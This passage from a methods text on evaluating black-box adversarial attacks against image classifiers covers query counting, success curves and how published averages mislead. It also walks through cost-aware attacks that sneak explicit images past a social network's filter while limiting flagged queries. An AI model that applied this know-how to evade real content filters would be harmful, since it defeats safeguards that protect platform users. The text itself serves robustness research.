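If many testers each drew their own sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Quadrupling the number of images halves the margin. The margin is widest at p = 50%, where it is 6.2 points for 250 images and 3.1 points for 1,000.

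The formula fails for very small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For nine successes out of ten, it gives an interval from 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 125 of 250 | 43.8% to 56.2% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

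The ten-image results come from Huang and Zhang's test of Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. They used few images and a budget of 500 queries because the service was expensive. Their attack, TREMBA, which searches among patterns learned from surrogate models, succeeded on nine images, and NES succeeded on seven. Huang and Zhang describe TREMBA's success rate as much higher than the other methods', but a difference of two images out of ten is too small to show that it is better than NES.

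The comparison remains weak even when we account for both attacks facing the same ten images. Only images where one attack succeeded and the other failed can favour either attack. With nine successes against seven, those images split either two to none or three to one in TREMBA's favour. If the attacks were equally good, each such image would be equally likely to favour either one. Two images would then both favour the same attack 50% of the time, and four would split three to one or more unevenly 62.5% of the time. The same test does distinguish TREMBA from AutoZOOM, which succeeded on only two images.

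Large samples can also leave small differences unresolved. On Yang and colleagues' first image set, SimBA++ had a success rate of 99.2% and LeBA 99.4%, a difference of about two images in 1,000. The Wilson interval for SimBA++ runs from 98.4% to 99.6%, which includes LeBA's rate. When attacks succeed on nearly every image, researchers cannot rank them by success rate and have to use the number of queries instead.

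A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which images were sampled, not for a biased choice of images or poor attack settings.

### Several attacks on the same image

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another, so testers often run several. The results can be combined by averaging the success rates or by taking the worst case for each image, which counts an image as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it. Over the M images that the classifier had right,

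worst-case success rate = (number of images broken by at least one attack) / M.

Suppose attack A breaks 600 of 1,000 images and attack B breaks 500. The average success rate is 55%. The worst case, the share of images that at least one attack breaks, is 60% if B breaks only images that A also breaks, and 100% if B breaks all 400 that A missed. You can't tell which from the two success rates alone. Now add a weak attack that breaks 100 images, all of which A also breaks. The average drops to 40%, as if the defence had improved, while the worst case does not change. The all-or-nothing rule of the 2018 competition also calculates the worst case, but states it as accuracy.

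Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by its worst case across attacks, since an image is safe only if every attack fails on it. Recording results for each image also helps detect gradient masking. If a white-box attack breaks 60% of the images and a query attack breaks 40%, the totals give no sign of masking. But if the query attack broke many images that the white-box attack did not, the gradients are probably misleading.

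For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the worst case, which is the smallest successful change found by any attack in their collection. They then plot the share of images on which every attack fails as the allowed size of the change, ε, grows, and call this curve the attack frontier. An attack outside the collection could still lower the curve.

Measuring the worst case can take more queries than running one attack. If A and B may each use 10,000 queries per image, an attacker who tries both may need 20,000, so the combined rate should not be compared with that of a single attack limited to 10,000. Scionis and colleagues set one total budget and divide it among the attacks. However, their "queries" include gradient calculations inside the network, which a black-box attacker cannot perform.

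### Doubtful successes

Some results satisfy one part of the definition but fail another, often because of rounding. Attack programs usually work with fractional colour values, and saving the image rounds these to whole levels. Huang and Zhang's limit of 0.03125 equals 7.97 levels. A change of that size rounds to 8 levels, or 0.03137, which is just over the limit. Rounding down to 7 keeps the image within the limit but gives up 12% of the allowed change.

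The excess is far too small to see, but these images no longer count as successes under the strict definition. A limit of exactly 8/255 avoids the problem. Rounding can also undo a success, particularly in decision-based attacks, which tend to finish with images that the classifier only just mislabels. The safe procedure is to save the image, load it again, measure the change and check the label with one more query. If the defence adds randomness, the result of even this check may depend on chance.

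If the limit on perturbation size is large, the classifier may fail without any clever attack. At an ℓ∞ limit of 38/255, Ozbulak and colleagues tried random noise and contrast changes on their 19,025 images, and about half of the images changed label on at least one of the seven networks. Random noise of the same size is therefore a useful control, because it shows how many of the failures would have happened without an attacker.

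Papers also differ on whether the classifier must have labeled the original image correctly for an attack to count as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change of label. Under that rule, changing a wrong label to the correct one would also count.

The most serious distortion comes from counting as successes the images that the defended network misclassified before the attack. Byun and colleagues used 250 ImageNet images to test a defence that combines small random input noise with adversarial training. They reported that a hybrid attack with 20,000 queries succeeded on 42.4% of the images, or 106. Excluding those misclassified before the attack lowered the rate to 16.4%. The difference of 26 points, or 65 images, is the same at every query budget they report for this defence. They seem to have removed the 65 images from the successes but still divided by 250.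 Dividing the remaining 41 successes by the 185 images that the network originally classified correctly gives 22.2%.

The same problem probably affects their main comparison. They report that the decision-based attack Sign-OPT, with 20,000 queries, succeeds 32.4% of the time against adversarial training and 7.2% against input noise, which makes the noise look more than four times as effective. Their results for the hybrid attack imply that the adversarially trained network mislabelled 65 of the 250 images before any attack, and the network with noise only 4. If the same images were wrong in both tests, excluding them gives success rates of 16 of 185, or 8.6%, for adversarial training and 14 of 246, or 5.7%, for noise. With so few images, that difference could easily be due to chance.

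## Query budgets and the curve of success against queries

A query attack has no natural end, so the tester stops it when the query budget Q runs out. The same budget can mean very different amounts of work, depending on what the tester counts.

### What to count

The safest rule is to count every image that the attacker sends to the target, whatever its purpose. A hybrid attack that starts from an image prepared on a surrogate uses one query to learn whether that image already works, so an immediate success counts as one query, not zero. If the attacker prepares ten images and tries them in turn, success with the tenth counts as ten queries. Calculations on the surrogate do not count. Queries that serve all the images at once, such as those for training a surrogate, are part of the set-up and need a separate figure.

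In gradient estimation, every noisy copy should be counted as a query. In their theoretical analysis, Javeri and colleagues count only one query per gradient step, although their formula needs m + 1 queries for m noisy copies. With m = 50, a budget of 1,000 queries allows 19 steps, not 1,000. Their conclusion still holds, because a defence that forces the attacker to take more steps also forces more queries, but the number of steps badly understates the number of queries.

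The mirrored copies that NES queries never include the current image itself, so the attacker must use a further query to find out whether the updated image works. This query is easy to overlook. Random search doesn't need it, because the query that tests a change also shows whether the attack has succeeded.

An attacker who sends copies in a batch may also use more queries than necessary. Suppose NES uses 50 copies per step plus one check. After three full steps, the classifier mislabels the twelfth copy in the fourth batch, and that copy is within ε. An attacker who sent the copies one at a time could stop after 3 × 51 + 12 = 165 queries. One who sent the whole batch has used 203, since the service processed, and perhaps charged for, every image. For the batch attack, a tester who left out the checks would wrongly report 200, and one who counted steps would wrongly report 4.

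Readers can sometimes infer the counting rule from the results. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reports median query counts for NES of 900, 1,200, 3,000 and 12,650 in different tests. All are multiples of 50, which suggests that the counts include only whole batches and omit any separate checks. With 50 copies per step, leaving out the checks lowers the count by only 2%.

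*Distributed Black-box Attack* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) gives pseudocode for a parallel version of SimBA that tests many directions at once. The pseudocode sends two images for each direction, one with the change added and one with it subtracted, but advances its counter by only one. Anyone who used that counter as the query count would report half the true number.

### From a million queries to a thousand

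| Work | Test | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2017 | Targeted, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 1,000,000 |
| Moon and colleagues, 2019 | Targeted, ImageNet | 100,000 |
| Huang and Zhang, 2019 | Targeted and untargeted, ImageNet | 50,000 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2019 | Score-based attacks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 20,000 |
| Moon and colleagues, 2019 | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 20,000 |
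| Moon and colleagues, 2019 | Untargeted, ImageNet | 10,000 |
| Javeri and colleagues, 2026 | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 1,000 |

Better attacks explain only part of this thousandfold fall. The largest budgets were for targeted attacks, which are harder. Moon and colleagues allowed ten times as many queries for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones on the same network. Ilyas and colleagues used even more queries, an average of 3.78 million per image, to make adversarial images that still worked after rotations of up to 30 degrees.

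A smaller query budget does not always change the result. Ilyas and colleagues' targeted NES attack on ImageNet succeeded on 99.2% of images with a budget of a million queries. Moon and colleagues ran NES on the same kind of test with a budget of 100,000 and adjusted settings, and it succeeded on 99.7%. Few of the attacks had needed the additional 900,000 queries. With a budget of 10,000, however, the attack could have broken at most about half of the images, because the median in the 2018 version of Ilyas and colleagues' paper was 11,550 queries.

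A success rate therefore has no meaning without its budget, as HopSkipJump's results with 5,000 and 20,000 queries illustrate.

A small query budget can make a network look more robust than it is, even if the network has no defence. With 1,000 queries, the ℓ2 version of Bandits succeeded on 82.68% of images against Javeri and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network. It probably failed on the other 17% because it ran out of queries. Their defence lowered the success rate to 0.94%, which is a large effect against an attacker who stops at 1,000 queries. They criticise defences based on randomness partly because an attacker can overcome them with a larger budget, but a test that ends at 1,000 queries can't show whether the same is true of their own defence.

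### The success curve

A success curve shows the result for every budget up to Q. For each attacked image i, let Tᵢ be the number of queries the attack had used when it first succeeded, with Tᵢ = ∞ if it never did. Over the M images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack,

S(q) = (number of images with Tᵢ ≤ q) / M.

The curve never falls as q grows, and its final value, S(Q), is the attack success rate. Plotting the curve requires no additional queries, because the tester only has to record Tᵢ for each image. Average query counts summarize the same data but differ in how they treat failures.

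Dong and colleagues plot accuracy, rather than the attack's success rate, against the number of queries. In their example, two defences both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 steps of an attack and the other after 100. The final accuracy is the same, but the second defence is clearly harder to break.

Reading the success rate for a smaller budget off the curve assumes that the attack would have run the same way with that budget. This may not hold for Square Attack, which shrinks its squares over the course of a run. An attacker who planned for only 1,000 queries might shrink them sooner and achieve a higher success rate than S(1,000) from a run of 10,000 queries.

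The curves of two attacks can cross, so which attack is better depends on the budget. In this invented example, attacks A and B target the same ten images. Attack A succeeds after 20, 40, 60, 90, 200 and 400 queries and fails on the other four images. Attack B succeeds after 300, 500, 700, 900, 1,100, 1,300, 1,500, 1,800 and 2,500 queries and fails on one image.

| Queries allowed | S(q) for attack A | S(q) for attack B |
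|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0% |
| 500 | 60% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 40% |
| 1,300 | 60% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 90% |

Attack A would rank as the stronger attack in a paper with a budget of 1,000 queries, and B would in a paper with a budget of 2,000. An attacker with 10,000 queries could run A for 400 queries, then switch to B on the images where A has not succeeded.

### What a flat end shows

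Attack A's curve is flat after 400 queries, which is good evidence that a larger budget would not help it much. The flat curve is not evidence that the four remaining images are safe from other attacks, and Attack B breaks at least three of them.

Moon and colleagues compared their own attack with NES and Bandits on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against an adversarially trained network, with a perturbation limit ε of 8/255 and a budget of 20,000 queries. Their attack changes every colour value by either +ε or −ε, working on large blocks of pixels first and then splitting them into smaller ones. NES made half of its successful attacks within 900 queries, after which its success rate rose much more slowly, to 29.5%. Bandits reached 38.6% and the block attack 48.0%. So at least 18.5% of the images had an adversarial example that NES did not find in 20,000 queries.

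They also marked the success rate of white-box PGD on their plots, which gives some idea of how much room an attack has to improve. But an attack can exceed that rate. On this network, 20 steps of PGD succeeded on 47.2% of the images, slightly fewer than the block attack.

A defence can also flatten the curve by misleading the attack. Javeri and colleagues tested AAA, an earlier defence that misleads attacks by altering the returned scores, on an ImageNet network with a budget of 1,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 26.74% of the images, with an average of 92 queries per success. Given that average, at most 18% of the successes can have taken 500 queries or more, so the curve was almost flat over the second half of the budget, which added at most 5 percentage points to the success rate. Yet Pendulum, a version of Square Attack adapted to such defences, succeeded on 40.53% of the images,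 apparently under the same limits.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the curve has flattened when it is still rising. If an attack's success rate rises 2 points every time the number of queries doubles, it rises only 2 points between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, which is hard to see on a linear axis but easier to see on a logarithmic one. Suya and colleagues note that the usual advice for white-box tests, to run an attack until it converges, also applies to black-box attacks. Doubling the query budget is a simple check, and trying a different attack is a stronger one.

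### Perturbation size at a fixed budget

The success curve is less suited to decision-based attacks that start from an image the classifier already gets wrong, because they use their queries to shrink the difference between that image and the original. Researchers therefore often fix the number of queries and report how small the difference has become.

Let dᵢ(q) be the size of the smallest successful change that the attack has found for image i within q queries. The usual summary is the median of dᵢ(q) over all images. The success rate comes from the same numbers:

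S(q, ε) = (number of images with dᵢ(q) ≤ ε) / M.

The median is thus roughly the limit at which the attack would succeed on half the images. We can infer little from it about success rates at other limits. Suppose one attack reaches distances of 1, 1, 2, 9 and 9 on five images, and another reaches 1.9, 1.9, 2, 2.1 and 2.1. Both have a median of 2. At a limit of 1.5, the first attack succeeds on 40% of the images and the second on none. At a limit of 3, the first succeeds on 60% and the second on all of them.

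Researchers can also fix a distance and count the queries needed to reach it. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) does this for a median ℓ2 distance of 10 on ImageNet. That is twice the limit Byun and colleagues used, so an attack can reach the target distance and still fail by their standard.

The ℓ2 distance also depends on the size of the image, because the same change per colour value gives a larger distance when there are more values. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues correct for this by dividing the distance by √d, where d is the number of colour values. They limit the result to √0.001, which allows an ℓ2 distance of 12.3 for an image 224 pixels wide and 16.4 for one 299 pixels wide.

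Plotting the success rate against ε at a fixed number of queries gives a second curve. If the attack minimises the change to the image, the tester can draw this curve without further runs by counting how many of the recorded distances are below each ε. An attack that works within a fixed limit has to run again for each limit. Dong and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest ε at which such an attack succeeds on each image. Those repeated runs are part of the testing and do not count towards the attacker's query budget.

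Moon and colleagues ran their untargeted ImageNet test at three ℓ∞ limits, with 10,000 queries each time, and retuned NES and Bandits for the smaller limits:

| Limit ε | NES | Bandits | Block attack | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80.3% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 74.8% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 48.2% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 99.5% |

The gap between NES and the block attack is 18 points at the largest limit and 33 at the smallest. PGD finds adversarial examples for nearly every image at 0.01, so most of the failures in that row come from the search and its budget, not from robustness in the network. Testing only at 0.05 would have understated the differences among the three query attacks.

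The ranking of defences can also reverse. Dong and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with different forms of adversarial training, PGD-AT and TRADES, under white-box attacks. TRADES was more accurate at a perturbation size of ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. They found similar reversals as the number of attack steps changed, and recommend publishing curves of accuracy against both perturbation size and number of steps.

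### When queries do not all cost the same

Ilyas and colleagues measured queries rather than running time because time depends on the attacker's hardware. Suya and colleagues list the practical reasons for limiting queries: the service's rate limits, its prices and the risk of raising suspicion. None of these applies to an attacker who has the model on their own machine with its weights locked inside encrypted hardware, so that attacker can query without limit despite having only black-box access.

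Suspicion does not fall equally on all queries. Salmani and colleagues consider someone trying to get explicit images past a social network's filter. Each image that the filter recognises may count as a violation, while one that gets through does not. They measure the cost of a decision-based attack as

total cost = c* × (queries that the classifier still labels correctly) + (all other queries),

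where c* is the price of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one. Counting queries in the usual way amounts to setting c* = 1.

They illustrate this with the rules of X, formerly Twitter, which allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after roughly 5 to 10 violations. Ordinary decision-based attacks have about half of their queries flagged, so with a limit of 10 violations an account would last for about 20 posts. Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoid flagged queries but can send about a million others for every hundred that are flagged. The hundred flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, and the million others would use about 400 more if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit. On these assumptions c* is about 240, and neither the total number of queries nor the number of flagged ones is a good guide to how many accounts an attacker needs.

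Salmani and colleagues change how the attack searches. To find where the label changes between an adversarial image and the original, most attacks repeatedly test the midpoint, and about half of these tests are flagged. Their method tests a point closer to the adversarial end, at 1/(c* + 1) of the remaining distance, which is a quarter of the way along when c* = 3. Most tests then go unflagged but rule out only a small part of the range, while an occasional flagged test rules out most of it. At c* = 1,000, testing the midpoint uses about 2.5 times as much of the query budget as their method. They change gradient estimation similarly, sampling around a point further inside the adversarial region and giving more weight to the flagged answers.

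Together, the two changes reduced HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance from 23.72 to 12.28 at c* = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000. At c* = 2 and a total cost of 10,000, they reduced it only slightly, from 2.24 to 2.13.

The ranking of the unmodified attacks also changed. HopSkipJump did better than GeoDA and SurFree at c* = 2 but worse than both at c* = 1,000. This may be due mostly to the number of queries allowed rather than to the extra weight given to flagged queries. If half of the queries are flagged, a weighted total of 10,000 at c* = 2 allows about 6,700 queries, while 250,000 at c* = 1,000 allows only about 500. HopSkipJump may simply make slower progress in its early queries.

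### Tests on commercial services

Laboratory tests usually run on a local copy of the classifier, which makes queries cheap but can make attacks look stronger. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025), a workshop paper by Wu and colleagues, argues that several common mistakes exaggerate the threat to cloud services. Their 2022 paper describes these mistakes in detail.

Many tests add the perturbation directly to the raw image, but services such as Google Cloud Vision and the image-tagging service Imagga accept images as JPEG files. JPEG compression may therefore act as a form of input denoising even when a service has no deliberate defence. Some attacks also send images with colour values below 0 or above 255, which a real service would reject. Bandits does this because it does not clip its noisy copies while estimating gradients. Other tests change the image after shrinking it to the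 classifier's input size, but a real attacker may not know that size and has to search the larger original.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 queries, both on local models and through a cloud service they had built from standard networks. Square Attack succeeded less often through the service and needed more queries. Bandits' success rate fell sharply. They attribute this to resizing, which discards some pixels of the large image, so changing those pixels does not affect the scores. SimBA's success rate was around 5% in both settings. The results support their point about preparing images realistically, but they do not measure how well Google's or Imagga's classifiers resist attack.

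Tests on real services have been small. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes a proof of concept against Google Cloud Vision that used several surrogates and succeeded after about 400 queries. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) reports attacks on Imagga with 20 images and a budget of 500 queries. It counted an attack as successful if the original top three labels no longer appeared in the service's list, which is stricter than changing one label. With 20 images, a success rate of 50% would have a 95% Wilson interval from 30% to 70%.

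Time also limits the number of queries. Wu and colleagues put a typical response time at 0.5 to 2 seconds, compared with more than 100 queries per second on a local graphics processor. At the slower speed, 1,000 queries sent one after another take 8 to 33 minutes, and a million take 6 to 23 days.

Sending queries together can make an attack much faster. Google's service answered one query in 0.45 seconds and 20 simultaneous ones in 1.12 seconds, about an eighth of the time that 20 separate queries would take. Imagga gained much less, taking 1.7 seconds for one query and 22 seconds for 20. When Wu and colleagues attacked several images at once on their own service, the total time fell about fivefold and the number of queries changed little. For a single image, the gain depends on the attack. NES can send all the noisy copies in a step together because they do not depend on each other, whereas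 standard Square Attack has to wait for each answer before making its next change. On a service like Google's, an attack that sends its queries together could therefore finish first even if it needs several times as many.

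## Average query counts when some attacks fail

Papers on query attacks usually report an average number of queries alongside the success rate. If an attack fails, the tester knows only that Q queries were not enough, and has to decide how to treat that attack in the average.

That decision can reverse a comparison between two attacks. In the earlier invented example, attacks A and B are run on ten images with a budget of 10,000 queries. A breaks six images, after 20, 40, 60, 90, 200 and 400 queries, and B breaks nine, after 300 to 2,500 queries.

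| Way of averaging | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successful attacks only | 135 | 1,178 |
| Mean over all images, each failure counted as 10,000 | 4,081 | 2,060 |
| Median over all images | 300 | 1,200 |
| All queries divided by the number of successes | 6,802 | 2,289 |

Attack A needs about a ninth as many queries on average as attack B if the tester ignores failures, but twice as many as B if each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

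### Leaving failures out

The success-only average is

U = (sum of Tᵢ over the images the attack broke) / (number of those images),

where Tᵢ is again the number of queries the attack had used when it first succeeded on image i. Andriushchenko and colleagues calculate all their query statistics this way, and Yang and colleagues do so in their main results because earlier studies had.

A stronger attack also breaks harder images, which take more queries and raise its average. A weaker attack fails on those images, so its average excludes them. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this effect on an undefended ImageNet network, Inception v3, with an ℓ2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images that both of these attacks and Bandits broke, SimBA-DCT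 averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. The failure rates imply that Square Attack averaged between 1,900 and 2,800 queries on the other images it broke.

Stopping an attack early also improves its success-only average. If the tester stops attack A after 100 queries, its average falls from 135 to 53, though it now succeeds on four images instead of six.

Defences can make the distortion much worse. Yang and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 behind the guided denoiser, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Bandits broke only 20.3% of the images, while SimBA broke 98.0%, yet Bandits appeared more efficient because it averaged 760 queries per success and SimBA averaged 972. The Bandits average was also lower than the 836 queries it needed without the denoiser.

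### Counting a failure as the full budget

The capped average includes every attacked image and counts each failure as Q queries. If s is the attack success rate,

C = (sum of min(Tᵢ, Q) over all M images) / M = s·U + (1 − s)·Q.

The second form lets a reader convert one average into the other if the paper gives the success rate and the budget. Yang and colleagues report both averages. They argue that leaving out failures is unreasonable because an attacker can't know in advance which images the attack will fail on. In their test of the guided denoiser, the capped average was 8,124 for Bandits and 1,152 for SimBA. These figures match the success rates much better than the averages that leave out failures.

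Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, also report both averages. They consider the success-only average more useful, but include the average over all images because the success-only average is misleading for attacks with low success rates. The choice affects a ranking in their own results. On an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 2,000 queries, a random-walk version of their attack averaged 540 queries over successful attacks, compared with 604 for SimBA-DCT. Over all images, SimBA-DCT was slightly ahead, averaging 779 queries to the random-walk version's 790.

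The supplement to *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) recalculates its average query counts with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. The full attack then has a lower average than a version without its main component, and the supplement attributes this to the full attack's higher success rate.

When an attack often fails, the capped average depends mostly on the success rate. Moon and colleagues report that NES fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 29.5% of images, with an average of 2,872 queries per success and a budget of 20,000. The capped average is therefore 14,947 queries, of which failures account for 14,100. An attack that found the same adversarial examples with half the queries would lower the capped average by less than 3%.

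When attacks almost always succeed, a few failures can decide which one ranks higher. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of P-RGF, an attack that uses a surrogate's gradient to guide its search, on an undefended ResNet-50. The first averaged 230 queries per success with a 98.7% success rate, and the second averaged 271 with a 99.3% success rate. That difference of about six images in 1,000 gave the second version the lower capped average, 339 queries against 357.

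### The area above the success curve

The capped average also has a simple geometric meaning. Consider one image that the attack breaks at query 60. After 0, 1, 2, … and 59 queries the image is still unbroken, which makes 60 counts. An image that the attack never breaks contributes Q counts. Adding up the counts for all images and dividing by M gives the capped average, but the share of images still unbroken after q queries is just 1 − S(q). So

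C = [1 − S(0)] + [1 − S(1)] + … + [1 − S(Q − 1)],

which is the area between the success curve and the 100% line, from zero queries to Q. The area under the curve is Q − C.

Li and colleagues calculated the area under the curve as a third measure, because images that need many queries have a large effect on an average. But the area contains the same information as their average over all images, since the two add up to approximately the query budget of 2,000. For their main attack on ResNet-50 under an ℓ2 limit, the average is 668 and the area is 1,331.3, which add up to 1,999.3. Every other pair in their results adds up to within 2% of 2,000.

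Raising the budget Q extends the area to the right, so the capped average rises unless the attack has already broken every image. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses the capped average for an attack that draws thin coloured rectangles over about 1% of the picture. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack averaged 1,045 queries with a budget of 5,000 and 1,469 with a budget of 10,000. The larger budget raised the average without making the attack less efficient, and the success rate rose from 90.0% to 92.8%.

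The success-only average rose too, from about 606 to 807, because the larger budget added a few successes that each took more than 5,000 queries. Neither average is comparable across papers with different budgets.

Readers can use the area to check published figures. Between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, the share of images that STROKE had not broken fell from 10.0% to 7.2%, so the additional area must be between 360 and 500 queries. The reported increase in its average, 424, is within that range. For IMPACT, a rival attack in the same comparison, the unbroken share fell from 12.8% to 10.0%, so its average should have risen by 500 to 640 queries. The reported rise is only 282, from 1,236 to 1,518. The two IMPACT averages therefore can't come from the same runs measured at two budgets. This may be because IMPACT searches differently when it has more queries, as Square Attack does.

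Attack A has a lower capped average than attack B at every budget up to about 3,260 queries. Above that, B's average is lower, because A's four failures raise its average more than B's slow start raises B's.

### The median

The median over all images is the number of queries at which the success curve passes 50%. To compute it, the tester ranks failures above every success and doesn't need to assign them a query count. If the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, a larger budget leaves the median unchanged, as long as the budget doesn't affect how the attack runs.

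If the attack breaks fewer than half of the images, we know only that the median query count is more than Q. A tester who records each failure as 10,000 queries will then get a median of exactly 10,000, which looks like a measurement but shows only that most attacks failed.

Many published medians cover only successful attacks. Such a median is the number of queries at which the success-rate curve reaches half its final height, which may be far below 50%. Moon and colleagues report a median of 900 queries for NES on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but NES had broken only about 15% of the images by then. Their own block attack has a median of 356 queries but broke 48.0% of the images within the limit of 20,000, so its median over all images is also above 20,000.

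Even a median over all images can hide large differences in performance. Attack A's median is 300 queries whether it would succeed on the other four images after 500 queries or never.

### Images that another attack also broke

A different solution is to compare attacks only on images where they have all succeeded. Moon and colleagues choose one reference attack, NES, because it was the weakest of their baselines, and average over the images it broke:

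U_ref = (sum of Tᵢ over the images that both attacks broke) / (number of those images).

They consider this fairer because a stronger attack's average no longer suffers from the difficult images it breaks just before the budget runs out. On the CIFAR-10 network, the averages changed considerably:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over its own successes | Mean over images NES also broke |
|---|---|---|---|
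| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| Block attack | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |

The block attack needed 33% fewer queries than Bandits on the first average and 53% fewer on the second. The second better compares how quickly the two attacks search, since it uses similar images for both. However, it covers at most 295 of the 1,000 images, and these are the easy ones. If the block attack broke all 295, it averaged about 2,900 queries on the others it broke, nearly twelve times its average on the 295. A defence that increased the number of queries needed only for the harder images would not change the last column.

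This average works as intended only if the reference attack is weaker than the attack being measured. In a targeted test on ImageNet, NES succeeded on 99.7% of the images and Bandits on 92.3%. Moon and colleagues report an average of 26,421 queries for Bandits in both columns, so they must have left out the images on which NES succeeded and Bandits failed. Counting each of those images at the full budget of 100,000 queries would have raised the average to about 32,000.

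Andriushchenko and colleagues average query counts over the images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded. This compares the attacks on the same images, but adding an attack can shrink the set and change all the averages.

### Queries per success

An attacker who wants a certain number of adversarial images, and does not care which, has to pay for the failures as well. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) therefore uses as its main measure the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. If every failed attack uses the whole budget, this equals

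C/s = U + Q·(1 − s)/s.

The last term is the number of queries used by failed attacks per success. In one test, NES attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 4,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 38.1% of the images and used 2,808 queries per attacked image, or 7,371 per success. Successful attacks averaged about 870 queries, and failed attacks used the remaining 6,500 or so.

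The number of queries per success becomes unstable when successes are rare. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, NES succeeded on 4.7% of 1,000 images and needed 83,881 queries per success. Ten fewer successes would have raised that number to about 106,000.

It also assumes that the attacker keeps going until the budget runs out. Attack A needs 6,802 queries per success with a budget of 10,000, but only 402 if the attacker stops after 400 queries on each image. An attacker with plenty of images could stop after 60 queries on each and need only 180 per success. The number of queries per success at a large budget can greatly overstate how many queries an attacker needs if they can choose easy targets.

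### An adjustment based on the best attack

Huang and Zhang wanted to compare attacks with different success rates and adjusted the averages as follows:

q* = [(s_max − s)·Q + s·U] / s_max.

Here s_max is the highest success rate of any attack in the same comparison. The formula averages each attack's queries over the number of images on which the best attack succeeded. If an attack succeeded on fewer images, the formula counts the difference as failures that used Q queries each. The best attack's adjusted average therefore equals its success-only average.

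A small test in the TREMBA paper shows how failed attacks can inflate an average query count. The test used ten images on Google Cloud Vision, with a budget of 500 queries per image. TREMBA broke nine images with an average of 8 queries. Trans-P-RGF, which is P-RGF started from an image prepared on a surrogate, broke six and has a published average of 167. Counting its three missing successes at 500 queries each gives 1,500, or 166.7 per image over nine images. Allowing for rounding, that leaves only six or seven queries in total for the six successful attacks, so nearly all of them succeeded on the first query. Trans-P-RGF broke fewer images than TREMBA but used fewer queries on those it broke, even though its published average is about twenty times as high.

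The adjustment can matter even when most attacks succeed. Against VGG-19, an undefended ImageNet network, AutoZOOM succeeded on 94.18% of the images, and its adjusted average is 5,184 queries with a budget of 50,000. The 5.82% of attacks that failed contribute 2,910 of those queries, more than half.

The adjusted average is closely related to the capped average:

q* = [C − (1 − s_max)·Q] / s_max.

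Both therefore rank the attacks in a table in the same order. But the adjustment subtracts the same number of queries from every attack, which increases the ratios between their averages. If two attacks have capped averages of 40,000 and 30,000 and the adjustment subtracts 25,000 from each, their ratio rises from 1.3 to 3.

### TREMBA against a network with feature denoising

Huang and Zhang used this adjustment in one of the few published tests of query attacks on a network with denoising blocks. TREMBA has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a generator on a surrogate, without querying the target. The generator's encoder E compresses an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, z. Its decoder D turns z into a perturbation,

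δ = ε · tanh(D(z)),

and the tanh function keeps every value between −ε and ε. Training adjusts the generator until its perturbations fool the surrogate by a wide margin.

In the second stage, the attacker starts from z = E(x) and uses NES and the target's scores to search for a better z. Each query still sends a complete image, but the search has far fewer dimensions, and most of the directions it tries are patterns that fool the surrogate. A variant, TREMBA-OSP, first uses the surrogate to improve the starting z.

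On ImageNet, Huang and Zhang attacked Xie and colleagues' ResNeXt-101 DenoiseAll, an adversarially trained network with denoising blocks throughout. They call it the most robust of those networks. Their surrogate was a similar network, the ResNet-152 with denoising blocks. On CIFAR-10, the target was a ResNeXt that they had adversarially trained themselves, and the surrogate was another adversarially trained network. The CIFAR-10 target had no denoising blocks, so its results can't be used to assess denoising.

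All the attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03125 and a budget of 50,000 queries. They were run only on images that the target had classified correctly. If the starting image already succeeded, the attack was counted as using one query. Each gradient estimate used 20 samples, so the budget allowed at most 2,500 steps. Huang and Zhang tuned the step size separately for each attack.

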